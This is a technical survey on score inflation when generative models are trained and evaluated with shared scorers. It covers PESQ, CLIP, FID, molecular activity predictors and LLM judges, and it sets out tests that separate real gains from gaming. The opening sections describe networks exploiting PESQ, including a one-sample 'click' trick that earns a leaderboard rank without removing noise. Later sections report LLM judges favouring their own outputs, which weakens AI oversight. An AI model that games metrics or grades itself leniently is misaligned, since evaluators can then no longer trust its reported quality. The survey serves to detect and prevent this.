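Speech enhancement removes background noise from recordings. Its most common score, PESQ, compares a processed recording with the clean original and predicts how listeners would rate it. PESQ is a hand-designed algorithm, so when a system is trained on it, training and evaluation share a formula rather than a neural network.

de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, trained one enhancement network to maximise PESQ, using a slightly modified version that gradients can pass through. They trained the same design to minimise the squared difference from the clean recording. POLQA is PESQ's official successor, and DNSMOS is a neural network that predicts listener ratings without the clean recording. SI-SDR measures the signal relative to the distortion, ESTOI estimates intelligibility, and word errors are a speech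 recogniser's mistakes:

| Recording | PESQ | POLQA | DNSMOS | SI-SDR | ESTOI | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy original | 1.97 | 3.11 | 2.69 | 8.4 dB | 0.79 | 8.3% |
| Trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 3.13 | 18.8 dB | 0.87 | 7.6% |
| Trained on PESQ | 3.82 | 1.46 | 2.06 | −19.8 dB | 0.84 | 8.5% |

This network's PESQ of 3.82 would have counted as state of the art, but ten audio experts who listened to ten recordings rated its output the worst, below the untouched noisy speech. By their judgement, none of the 1.85-point rise in PESQ reflected better sound. The words remained about as intelligible, but the network had added high-pitched artefacts.

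De Oliveira and colleagues also trained a network to raise PESQ while making the distortion as large as possible, to expose other loopholes. It learned to put a loud click at the start of each recording. They then made the click without a network by replacing only the first value of each noisy recording with 666. PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46, enough for fourth place on a public leaderboard at the time, although this removed none of the noise.

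The click works because PESQ first matches the loudness of the two recordings by their total power. One huge value dominates that total, so PESQ gets the level of the speech wrong and underestimates the noise. Later steps multiply the first value by zero, so the click doesn't affect them directly. With a more robust loudness estimate, the click had almost no effect on the differentiable version of PESQ, whose scores stayed close to those of ordinary PESQ. The change didn't remove the other loopholes, including those that led to the high-pitched artefacts.

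When De Oliveira and colleagues optimised individual recordings using the differentiable version of PESQ, the ordinary PESQ scores of some recordings eventually began to fall while the differentiable scores kept improving, so the optimiser was exploiting details of the implementation. They note that such failures depend on the weights in the loss and on random starting values. Their experiment does not measure how often training on PESQ has this effect in practice, only that it can.

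### Language models that judge their own kind

Metrics such as CometKiwi score a translation against its source, without a reference translation. Deutsch and colleagues argued in 2022 that such a metric is itself a generator that can be optimised. Anyone who has the metric can search for the highest-scoring text, which is in effect the metric's own translation. A better translation will score lower if the metric doesn't measure what makes it better. The objection is weak if the metric is accurate, because the highest-scoring text would then also be a good translation. The search is harder with a reference-based metric because the test reference is normally hidden, so minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding has to use other candidates in its place.

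A language model used as a judge can grade answers it wrote itself or select among another model's outputs. When Pombal and colleagues used the judge Prometheus 2 to select Chinese-to-English translations through minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, the average score it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Replacing a translation metric with a language model therefore doesn't prevent interference if that model also selects the translations.

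A judge can be biased even if nobody has optimised anything against it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), drawing on work by Panickssery and colleagues (2024) and others, defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes that a judge's high rating of its own answer doesn't by itself establish this bias, because the answer may be better.

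Comparing several judges on the same answer helps to separate the two. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this with medical answers and found that every judge, including models whose answers seldom came first, ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Removing the detailed grading criteria did not weaken the bias. Revealing the models' names reduced it by about 8%, so hiding them is not much of a safeguard.

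For related models, *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the bias as

$$\Delta_{\text{self}}(G)=\text{WR}(J_{\text{same}},G)-\text{avg}\,\text{WR}(J_{\text{others}},G)$$

where WR is how often a judge prefers outputs from generator $G$, $J_{\text{same}}$ is a judge from the same model family, and $J_{\text{others}}$ are the remaining judges. The bias was 3.80 percentage points for a Gemma judge and 2.63 for a LLaMA judge, each rating smaller models from its own family. These values are small, but they could decide a close comparison. They may also be too low if the outside judges share some of the same preferences.

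A judge from a different model family than the generator may still not be independent of it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, even outside their own family. Other work it cites links self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. If judges favour text that has low perplexity for them, a generator trained to imitate a judge's style could gain an advantage without sharing any weights with it.

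## Tests that separate an inflated score from a real improvement

Two networks can share errors without sharing weights, so a list of a generator's components isn't enough to determine whether its score is inflated. Six tests give better evidence, though any of them can produce a false positive or miss real gaming.

### Scoring real data

The easiest test is to score real data. For a text-to-image model, evaluators take photographs with human-written captions and score them the same way as the generated images, using the same number of images at the same resolution. If the generated images score higher even though anyone can tell them from photographs, the scorer overrates them. Training against the scorer is a likelier cause if a different scorer rates the photographs higher, as happened whenever Jain and colleagues changed the model that graded their 3D scenes.

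A generator that outscores real images may have an inflated score, but the result doesn't prove it, because photographs can be at a disadvantage. A caption describes a photograph incompletely. If a picture captioned "a man walking his dog" also shows kites and a pier, its vector reflects those too, while a generator can draw only the man and the dog. Hinz and colleagues found that images from OP-GAN outscored photographs on a metric that played no part in training, including the captioning network used to compute it. The network described each image, and CIDEr compared the description with the original caption. Photographs scored 0.795 and OP-GAN's images scored 0.819.

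With FID, real validation photographs are at a disadvantage to generated images because of the reference set. On ImageNet, researchers usually compare generated images with the training photographs, which the generator learned from. Training pulls the mean and covariance of the generated images' features towards those of the training set, but nothing does this for the validation photographs.

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, showed that a useless generator can score well by staying close to its training data. Their AddCarbon model takes a molecule from the training set and inserts one carbon atom. On a benchmark based on the Fréchet ChemNet Distance, FID's counterpart for molecules, it scored 0.871 out of 1, higher than four of the five proper generators it was compared with. It also received the maximum novelty score,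 because that metric penalizes only exact copies of training molecules.

Comparing real images with each other also shows what a good score is. Hinz and colleagues compared 30,000 COCO training photographs with the validation set and got an FID of 6.09, so a generator needs an FID of only about 6 on this test, rather than 0, to match real photographs.

A score below that of real data doesn't rule out gaming. A clean recording compared with itself gets the highest possible PESQ score, so no system can beat real data on that metric. Yet the network that de Oliveira and colleagues trained on PESQ sounded worse than the unprocessed noisy recordings.

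### Following the scores through training

For the second test, developers save the generator at regular intervals during training. They generate outputs from each checkpoint with the same prompts and starting noise, then plot the training score beside one or more held-out scores. The warning sign is a training score that keeps improving after the held-out scores have started to worsen, as CLIP's did in the AdvFD experiments.

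The scores need a common unit. One option is to divide each change by the standard deviation of that score across the original generator's outputs, but a noisier scorer will still appear to lag. Suppose the standard deviations are 1 for quality, 0.5 for the training scorer's error and 1 for the held-out scorer's error. A real improvement of 1 in quality then raises the training score by 0.89 of its standard deviations and the held-out score by 0.71, even without gaming. A held-out score that starts to fall while the training score keeps rising is therefore better evidence of gaming than one that rises more slowly.

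A held-out score can also level off because it has reached its ceiling, or because it doesn't measure what improved. If the held-out scorer shares errors with the training scorer, its score may keep rising while quality falls. When all the scores worsen together, unstable training is the more likely explanation.

Developers who use the held-out curve to pick a checkpoint also start to optimise for it. The highest of 50 noisy scores is probably a little too high, so the final result should come from a different scorer.

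### Training without the shared component

The curves don't show what would have happened without the shared component. The most direct way to find out is to train the same generator twice, with the same data and number of steps, and leave the shared loss out of one run. Evaluators then grade both versions with the shared scorer, $S$, and a held-out scorer, $H$. If a given improvement moves both scores equally,

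$$\text{inflation}\approx(S_{\text{with}}-S_{\text{without}})-(H_{\text{with}}-H_{\text{without}})$$

Suppose the loss raises R-precision from 45% to 70% when measured with the shared encoder, and from 48% to 58% when measured with a held-out one. The 10-point rise estimates the real improvement, and the other 15 points of the shared encoder's rise are inflation. If the shared encoder's score falls when the loss is removed, that alone isn't evidence of gaming, since the loss may also have improved the images.

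One run of each version is rarely enough to compare them. Hinz and colleagues trained every variant of their generator three times. With up to ten objects per image, the standard deviation ranged across variants from 0.2 to 1.0 points for R-precision and from 0.4 to 1.1 for FID. A difference of about a point between two single runs could therefore be chance.

The control also needs its own tuning. If developers chose the learning rate and training time with the shared loss in place, the version without it may score worse on both scorers than it would with its own settings. The loss then appears to improve the model more than it really does.

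If retraining takes too much compute, an existing generator trained without the component can serve as the control, as DF-GAN did for DAMSM. But every other difference between the two designs then also affects the result.

### Changes that should barely matter

A score that depends on fine patterns in an image can collapse when those patterns change slightly. Evaluators can test for this without retraining a model. They apply a mild change, such as a small crop, JPEG compression or conversion to greyscale, to both the generated images and photographs with the same captions. If the generated images lose a much larger share of their score than the photographs do, part of that score probably depended on details that don't matter to people.

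Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FoCLIP*, made images with this weakness on purpose. They adjusted the pixels of a picture $x$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s(x,c_i)+\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big(s(x,c_i)\big)+\beta\,P(x)$$

where $s(x,c_i)$ is CLIP's cosine similarity between the picture and the $i$-th of $N$ texts. The variance term keeps the picture from matching one text at the expense of the others, and $P(x)$ penalises colour values outside a permitted range. One picture reached an average similarity of nearly 0.66 to ten texts naming famous artworks. Even well-matched pairs seldom get above 0.3.

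Converting the optimised images to greyscale cut their CLIP similarity by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the originals. At those rates, an optimised image with a similarity of 0.60 would drop to 0.22 and an original with 0.25 would drop to 0.23, so the optimised image would no longer score higher. Chen and colleagues suspect that CLIP relies heavily on colour when it matches images to text.

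They built a detector that flags an image if converting it to greyscale sharply lowers its similarity score, both in absolute terms and as a share of the original score. It was 91% accurate on images from 25 ImageNet classes, with 50 images per class. That figure is probably too high, because they tuned the two thresholds on the same images.

It is also unclear how well the test works on trained generators, because Chen and colleagues optimised individual pictures. They doubt that their detector suits every method, particularly when optimised images score only slightly above the originals. Ba and colleagues saw such a small gain when they trained on CLIP alone, which raised the CLIP score by about 7%.

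Greyscale removes information needed to match a caption like "a red bus", so the photographs need the same captions. The test also misses visible exaggeration. A generator can inflate R-precision by painting a white background whenever a caption mentions snow, and that background stays white in greyscale. If training included random crops or colour shifts, training will have favoured patterns that survive them, so the test should use other changes.

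The same idea works for sound. The loud click that de Oliveira and colleagues used to raise PESQ occupied only the first value of each recording. Setting that value to zero would not audibly change the speech, but it should bring PESQ back to about its original level.

### Blind choices by people

People can judge the outputs directly, without being told which version produced each one. Evaluators choose prompts at random, generate one output per version for each prompt without discarding any, and shuffle their order. They then ask the judges about the quality the score is meant to measure, such as which image fits the caption better. If the score has clearly risen but the judges show no preference, or prefer the older version, the score is probably inflated.

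A small study can miss a real preference. With $n$ independent judgements and a nearly even vote, the 95% margin of error is about $98/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points. The margin is about 10 points for 100 judgements and 3 for 1,000, so it takes about 400 judgements to distinguish a 55% preference from an even split. Several votes on the same image are not fully independent, which makes the real margin wider.

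Large studies of human preference can find differences that held-out scores miss. In Hinz and colleagues' study, which collected 10,000 judgements, people chose AttnGAN's images about 2 percentage points more often than those of a version with an added object pathway. The uncertainty on each model's rate was about 0.4 points. Yet the two generators had nearly the same FID (33.1 and 33.4) and nearly the same rate of detected objects (25.9% and 25.5%).

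Human raters miss problems too. A rater who sees only the translation can't tell that a year is wrong, and one who compares single images can't tell that a generator draws nearly the same picture every time. Raters may also share the biases of preference predictors such as HPS and PickScore, which were trained on human choices. If people tend to pick the more colourful image at a glance, a generator that games the predictor with strong colours may also win human comparisons. It helps to ask raters narrower questions, such as whether a hand has the right number of fingers.

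### Control scorers trained on separate data

Nobody can see whether a molecule will act on a protein, and laboratory tests are slow and expensive. Drug researchers therefore often rely on a network or another statistical model that predicts activity, and let a generator search for molecules with high predicted scores. Renz and colleagues devised the cleanest test for gaming in this setting:

1. Divide the molecules with known activity at random into two halves with the same proportion of active ones.
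2. Train the optimisation scorer on the first half.
3. Train a second scorer, the model control, on the same half with a different random seed.
4. Train a third scorer, the data control, on the other half.
5. Let the generator maximise the optimisation scorer's output, and record all three scores as it does so.

Each scorer was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and its score is the share of trees that classify a molecule as active. All three scorers have the same design, task and scale, so their scores are much easier to compare than those of encoders as different as DAMSM and CLIP. If the optimisation score rises above the model control score, the generator has exploited quirks of one particular forest. A gap between the optimisation score and the data control score can also come from quirks of the training half.

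Renz and colleagues ran three kinds of generator ten times each on three proteins. The optimisation score outpaced both control scores for every combination of generator and protein, and the data control score sometimes stopped rising or even fell. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the study, reports that the data control lagged further behind the optimisation score than the model control did, so quirks of the data mattered more than those of a single forest. Many high-scoring molecules contained reactive groups or chains that would be impractical to make. Renz and colleagues recommended stopping the optimisation when the control scores stop rising.

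### How much of the gap is gaming

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the gap but disputed its cause. Renz and colleagues had assumed that the scorers agree on ordinary molecules. To check this, Langevin and colleagues set aside a tenth of the data before splitting the rest into halves, added close variants of the molecules they had set aside, and scored them all.

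The scorers gave different results before any optimisation. Among the molecules with the highest optimisation scores, the optimisation and data control scores differed by about 0.3 on average for all three proteins. For EGFR, which had only 40 active molecules among 842, the top molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 with the optimisation scorer and below 0.2 with the data control.

This disagreement provides a baseline. Suppose a generator's molecules score 0.55 with the optimisation scorer and 0.15 with the data control, a gap of 0.40. If untouched molecules that score 0.55 with the optimisation scorer score 0.18 with the data control, they already have a gap of 0.37, and the generator has added only 0.03. Langevin and colleagues made this comparison across the full range of scores. The control scores did not fall below the range expected from the untouched molecules, so the initial disagreement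 could explain the whole gap.

They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out exploitation by the generators. The baseline is also weakest at very high scores, where it matters most, because few ordinary molecules score that high. If a generator's molecules score higher than all of the ordinary ones, there are no ordinary molecules with similar scores to compare them with.

Langevin and colleagues then built two tasks on which the scorers agreed from the start. For the protein ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves. For JAK2, they used more trees and made each tree less specialised. The gap largely disappeared in both tasks. But they also started the generators from the set-aside molecules instead of a random sample from a general database, so the agreement between the scorers may not be the only reason.

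Pairing similar molecules also makes the data control less independent. Each ALDH1 scorer learned from only 64 molecules, each with a very similar molecule in the other half, so the scorers probably shared many errors. The control scores rose along with the optimisation score, yet one generator still produced implausible molecules with repeated rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds.

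Part of the dispute is about what counts as gaming. Langevin and colleagues ask whether a generator does worse than simply picking the highest-scoring ordinary molecules. But picking this way also favours molecules that the scorer overrates, so by the definition used here it can inflate the score too. The raw gap between the scorer's and the data control's scores isn't a reliable measure of that inflation. A data control trained on only about 20 active molecules may give a low score to a truly active molecule simply because it is unlike those 20.

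Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami (2023), in *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies*, judged that the two earlier studies had left no consensus. They split the average overestimate into two parts:

$$\underbrace{J(\hat G,\hat f)-J(\hat G,f_\infty)}_{\text{limited data}}+\underbrace{J(\hat G,f_\infty)-J^\star(\hat G)}_{\text{unsuitable scorer}}$$

Here $J(\hat G,f)$ is the average score that scorer $f$ gives to the molecules from generator $\hat G$, and $J^\star$ is their true average score. The scorer $\hat f$ was trained on the available data, and $f_\infty$ is the same type of scorer trained on unlimited data. A control scorer of the same type can reveal only the first part, because more data would not remove the second.

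To measure both parts, Kajino and colleagues treated an existing predictor's outputs as the truth and trained new scorers to imitate them. With 128 training molecules, the second part was roughly twice the first, so a control scorer would miss most of the overestimate. The generators trained on different samples were also very similar. Kajino and colleagues concluded that the first part came mainly from the scorer's small sample, rather than from reusing that sample to train and test the generator. This supports Langevin and colleagues' emphasis on poor data.

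Kajino and colleagues also criticise splitting for measuring the first part. It leaves less data for each scorer, and the resulting error shrinks no faster than the overestimate as the dataset grows. They prefer the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with repeats allowed, and trains a scorer and a generator on it. The original scorer then grades that generator, and the estimate is the average gap between the two scorers' grades over many such samples. In their experiment, the estimate was somewhat too low but still corrected the scores well. It required training 20 generators, which is feasible for a small molecule model but not for most image generators.

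The split design could also work for an image reward model if its developers divided the human preference votes and trained one model on each half. But if both models started from the same CLIP encoder, they would share its blind spots.

### An order for the tests

Before training, developers have to decide whether to reserve data for control scorers and how often to save checkpoints. They can then run the tests in order of effort. Scoring real data and slightly altered images takes little computation, and plotting the saved checkpoints takes somewhat more. Blind comparisons of outputs should usually come before retraining a large generator, because they can show whether the outputs improved at all. Retraining shows how much the shared component contributed.

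| Order | Test | What it needs | What points to gaming | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Control scorers on separate data | Enough labelled data to divide | The gap grows beyond that on untouched data | The controls share errors or know too little |
| 1 | Real data | Real examples, scored in the same way | Plainly worse outputs beat real ones on the shared scorer only | Captions are incomplete, or the reference is the training set |
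| 2 | Harmless changes | Altered copies of generated and real outputs | Generated outputs lose a much larger share of their score | Visible exaggeration survives the changes |
| 3 | Scores through training | Saved checkpoints and held-out scorers | The training score improves while held-out scores worsen | Held-out scorers share errors or miss the improvement |
| 4 | Blind choices | Several hundred judgements or more | The score rises without a matching preference | People overlook errors or lack of variety |
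| 5 | Training without the component | A second version, ideally trained several times | The shared score gains more than held-out scores do | The control is badly tuned, or the scales differ |

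## Choosing scorers that took no part in training

Several of these tests rely on a held-out scorer, which helps only if its errors differ from those of the training scorer. If the two scorers' errors are equally large, as in the best-of-100 example, and have a correlation of $\rho$, the held-out scorer reveals a fraction $1-\rho$ of the inflation. Averaging ten such scorers wouldn't reveal any more, because each one overrates the winner by the same amount on average. A single scorer whose errors are uncorrelated with the training scorer's would reveal all of the inflation on average.

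### How far apart two scorers can be

Scorers can differ in their weights, architecture, training data or kind of judgement. The table shows what each difference leaves in common if a generator's training used CLIP ViT-B/16:

| What differs | Example of a held-out scorer | What it still shares with CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The same network, trained again from a different random start | Architecture, training data and task |
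| Architecture | CLIP ViT-B/32, which divides images into larger patches | Training data and task |
| Training data | LiT B/32, which learned from other captioned images | The task of matching images with captions |
| Kind of judgement | An object detector, or a person | Possibly some training photographs or biases |

Even a small difference between the scorer and the model used in training can be enough to expose gaming. Jain and colleagues' 3D scenes no longer outscored photographs when they were scored with a closely related CLIP model. But *GLIDE*'s developers suspected that adversarial patterns had carried over from one CLIP model to another. The two cases differ in too many ways to show when such patterns transfer.

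A scorer that learned a different task from the encoder used in training can expose changes that a related scorer misses. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* includes a version of JiT-L trained to work in one step, with SigLIP as the only encoder in the loss. Compared with the 50-step original, its CLIP score improved from 25.82 to 13.68, but its MAE score worsened from 8.07 to 27.68. MAE, unlike CLIP, had learned a different task from SigLIP. A check with CLIP alone would have missed this damage, though some of it may have come from the change from 50 steps to one.

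Language models allow more direct measurements of shared errors, because researchers can check their answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called error consistency:

$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they agree on 91%, $k$ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, also uses the probabilities the models give to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

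Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the questions to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for accuracy, they still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

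Excluding the judge from the models under test is therefore not enough. Goel and colleagues also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, which would make independent judges harder to find. They studied only language models, so it is unclear whether image encoders are converging in the same way.

### Replacing the encoder in FID

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) examines which image metrics agree with human judgment. More than 1,000 paid participants looked at images and judged whether each was real or generated. Their 207,000 responses covered 41 generators and four datasets. Participants made more mistakes on images from more realistic generators, so the error rate served as a measure of realism.

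Diffusion models were the most realistic on three of the four datasets, yet GANs often had a lower FID. Differences in variety did not explain this. Stein and colleagues then compared nine encoders, using gradients to map which parts of an image affected the Fréchet distance. As in Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' study, Inception mostly ignored the faces in portraits. ConvNeXt had similar faults, despite its newer architecture and larger training set. DINOv2, which learned without labels, responded to the overall scene as well as to the main objects. Replacing Inception with DINOv2 resolved the disagreement with the participants.

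This is good evidence for DINOv2, but it may be slightly too favourable because the researchers used the same generators to choose DINOv2 from nine encoders. The participants also judged only realism, not variety.

CMMD, which Jayasumana and colleagues proposed in *Rethinking FID* (2024), uses CLIP's features and replaces the Fréchet formula with the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

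$x$ and $x'$ are the features of two real images, and $y$ and $y'$ are those of two generated images. The similarity $k$ is 1 for identical vectors and near 0 for distant ones. If the average similarity is 0.6 among real images, 0.7 among generated images and 0.5 between the two groups, the result is 0.3. This formula can detect differences that leave the mean and covariance unchanged.

CMMD's new encoder, CLIP, probably matters more than its new distance formula. Stein and colleagues found that a related kernel distance and the Fréchet distance ranked generators almost identically when both used the same encoder. CMMD is therefore a poor choice for scoring a generator that learned from CLIP.

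### Replacing CLIPScore

CLIPScore has the same problem. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, compared it with human ratings of how well images match COCO captions, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Source of the images | CLIPScore | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| LAFITE | 0.82 | 3.73 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.78 | 4.35 |
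| Real photographs | 0.76 | 4.78 |
| CogView2 | 0.68 | 3.55 |
| GLIDE, small public version | 0.68 | 2.96 |

LAFITE, a GAN whose training loss uses CLIP, has the highest CLIPScore, but raters placed it well below Stable Diffusion and the photographs. Stable Diffusion also has a higher CLIPScore than the photographs, and its training loss doesn't use CLIP, so training against CLIP only partly explains why generated images outscore photographs.

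Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, replaced the cosine similarity with a question. They ask a model that can answer questions about images whether image $i$ shows text $t$. The score is the probability of the answer "Yes":

$$\text{VQAScore}(i,t)=P(\text{Yes}\mid i,q(t))$$

where $q(t)$ is the question containing the text. This works better for captions that depend on word order, which CLIP often ignores. On Winoground, a benchmark of such cases, each item has two images and two captions, and a scorer must match them correctly in both directions. CLIPScore succeeds on 7.8% of the items, VQAScore on 46.0% and people on 85.5%, while guessing would succeed on 16.7%.

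VQAScore also agrees better than CLIPScore with human judgement of generated images. Given a random pair of images from the DrawBench benchmark, one that raters accepted as a match and one that they rejected, VQAScore ranks the accepted image higher 85.3% of the time. CLIPScore does so 49.1% of the time, which is about chance.

However, the best version of VQAScore takes its image features from CLIP's vision encoder. The language model that processes those features was trained separately, but it can't recover details that the encoder discards. A generator that exploits the encoder's errors may therefore raise VQAScore too. Lin and colleagues also point out that the score doesn't measure aesthetics.

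Object detectors check only whether the objects in the caption are present. In *Likelihood-Based Text-to-Image Evaluation with Patch-Level Perceptual and Semantic Credit Assignment*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) compared several metrics with human ratings of 11 generators. Semantic Object Accuracy had a Spearman correlation with the ratings of 0.74 when averaged by kind of object and 0.79 when averaged by image, compared with 0.24 for FID. But Semantic Object Accuracy covers only the objects in COCO, and its detector isn't held out for CPGAN.

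### Scoring images by another generator's likelihood

A generator can also serve as a scorer. Chen, Deng and colleagues propose LEICA, a metric that uses the generator OFA. OFA represents an image as a sequence of codes, each describing a small region, and predicts each code from the caption and the preceding codes. If OFA gives an image's codes a high probability, the image should look realistic and fit its caption.

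A few rare codes can distort this likelihood. For a caption about a bathroom with a blue shower curtain, Stable Diffusion's image was much better than OP-GAN's but had a lower average likelihood, 0.00014 compared with 0.00080. LEICA ignores codes whose probability is below a threshold, one in a billion by default. With those codes removed, the better image scored higher, averaging 0.0033 compared with 0.0017 for OP-GAN's. LEICA also uses CLIP to give more weight to regions that match the caption.

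The version with the larger OFA model had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with the human ratings. With only 11 generators, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.7 and 0.98. Without CLIP weighting, the correlation was still 0.86, so evaluators could leave CLIP out when scoring a generator that learned from it.

In theory, plain likelihood favours the generator that computes it. If generator $Q$ makes the images and generator $P$ scores them, the average log-likelihood is

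$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[\log P(y)]=-H(Q)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

where the entropy $H(Q)$ measures the variety of the images, and the KL divergence is 0 only if $Q$ and $P$ produce the same distribution. Among equally varied generators, $P$ therefore gets the highest score.

Less variety also raises the score. Suppose two images fit a caption equally well, but $P$ draws the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. A generator that draws each half the time gets an average of −0.92, while $P$ gets −0.50. A generator that always draws the first image gets the highest score, −0.22.

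LEICA's adjustments may reduce this bias, but they are not guaranteed to remove it. Chen, Deng and colleagues concluded that the metric would not favour any particular model, but they did not test the case where favouritism is most likely, because OFA was not among the 11 generators. A better test would include two generators that can compute likelihoods, use each as the scorer in turn, and check whether each ranks higher under its own likelihood than in human rankings.

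### When DINOv2 stops being independent

Some image generators are now trained using DINOv2, so it is no longer a held-out encoder for them. REPA, a training method, pulls a generator's internal features for a noisy training photograph towards DINOv2's features for the clean version. REPA-E extends this to the network that compresses the images. RAE instead trains a generator to produce DINOv2 features, which a decoder turns into pixels. REPA does not pass finished images through DINOv2 during training, so the overlap between training and evaluation is less direct than when the Fréchet distance is the loss.

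The per-encoder results in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* help show whether these generators do unusually well on DINOv2. The scores are FDr, so lower is better. SiT is the generator to which REPA was added, and BAR-L is a strong generator of a different design:

| Generator | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT | 1.26 | 2.02 | 7.89 | 5.62 | 16.14 | 17.69 |
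| SiT with REPA | 0.85 | 1.22 | 4.27 | 3.85 | 9.87 | 12.65 |
| Change with REPA | −33% | −40% | −46% | −31% | −39% | −28% |
| REPA-E | 0.70 | 1.28 | 2.44 | 2.52 | 5.04 | 6.28 |
| RAE-XL | 0.69 | 1.79 | 2.11 | 3.30 | 3.79 | 7.87 |
| BAR-L | 0.61 | 0.78 | 3.29 | 4.20 | 6.60 | 5.98 |

REPA's improvement is largest on DINOv2, at 46%, but most of it also appears on the other five encoders, where it averages 34%. The extra 12 points on DINOv2 could be inflation, or DINOv2 may be sensitive to real improvements that the other encoders don't capture. The REPA version also used classifier-free guidance during only part of the denoising process, which may account for some of the change. By contrast, when Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B directly on the DINOv2 distance, the DINOv2 score fell by 79% and the CLIP score by only 32%.

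REPA-E's lead over SiT is 69% on both DINOv2 and SigLIP, so DINOv2 no longer stands out. RAE-XL's result depends much more on the encoder. It beats BAR-L by 36% on DINOv2 and 43% on SigLIP, but loses to it on Inception, ConvNeXt and CLIP. Because the lead is even larger on SigLIP, sharing DINOv2 with the metric can't be the whole explanation. Still, a comparison using only DINOv2 would put RAE-XL clearly ahead, while one using only CLIP would favour BAR-L.

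### Selection, private scorers and new scorers

Choosing between versions of a generator by a held-out score makes the scorer less independent, just as choosing a checkpoint by that score does. If a team compares 20 equally good versions, and chance alone makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of the 20 will on average score about 0.19 better than it should. The effect grows as more teams keep the designs that do well on the same public metric. Stein and colleagues used the checkpoints and settings with the lowest FID for each generator, so this selection can affect even a study of FID's faults.

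Keeping a scorer private prevents developers from using its gradients to train a generator. But if they can submit 100 versions and see each score, they can still pick the one that scores highest. Organisers can reduce this selection by limiting submissions. They also need to avoid building the private scorer from a popular public encoder, because a generator that exploits that encoder may exploit the scorer too.

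Rotation means using a different scorer in each round of a competition. This limits how long developers can optimise for any one scorer, but it makes scores from different rounds hard to compare unless organisers keep the old outputs and score them again.

The cleanest option is to train a new scorer after the generator is finished, because that scorer cannot have influenced the generator through gradients or selection. It may still share errors with older scorers if it is trained on the same task and data, so changing only the random initialization is not enough.

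### What a sound human evaluation reports

Human raters are the most independent check, but a poorly run study can be misleading. Of the 37 text-to-image papers that Otani and colleagues reviewed, 17 relied entirely on automatic metrics. Of the 20 that used human raters, 18 reported the number of images, but only four reported the number of ratings per image, and none reported how well the raters agreed. Many of the 20 used fewer than 100 images per generator.

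Otani and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. When they asked for an image's quality on a scale from "very poor" to "very good", alpha was only 0.18. It rose to 0.39 when they asked whether the image looked real or AI-generated and described each possible answer precisely. More specific answers also raised agreement on caption match from 0.07 to 0.26.

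The choice of raters also mattered. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who met only age and experience requirements took about 12 seconds per image and gave Stable Diffusion 3.81 out of 5 for realism. Workers with Amazon's "Master" status took 25 seconds and gave it 2.65. Real photographs received 4.78 from the first group and 4.58 from the second, so the gap between real and generated images was about twice as large with the more careful raters.

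Such studies need not be very expensive. Otani and colleagues paid $0.05 per task, or $750 for the 15,000 tasks in their COCO study before any platform fees, and collected the ratings in 30 hours. For a stable ranking of their four generators, they recommend more than 100 prompts in one passage and more than 500 in another. Ranking closely matched generators takes more prompts.

A sound study should report:

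- how the researchers chose the prompts and images, and whether they discarded any;
- the number of prompts, raters and ratings per image;
- the exact questions, answer labels, image size and any reference image;
- how they recruited and screened raters, what they paid and how long each task took;
- the agreement between raters, the size of the difference and its statistical uncertainty.

How the images are shown also affects the result. Stein and colleagues object to showing several at once, because a single image can determine the judgement of the whole set. This criticism applies to the nine-image grids in the FD-loss preference study.

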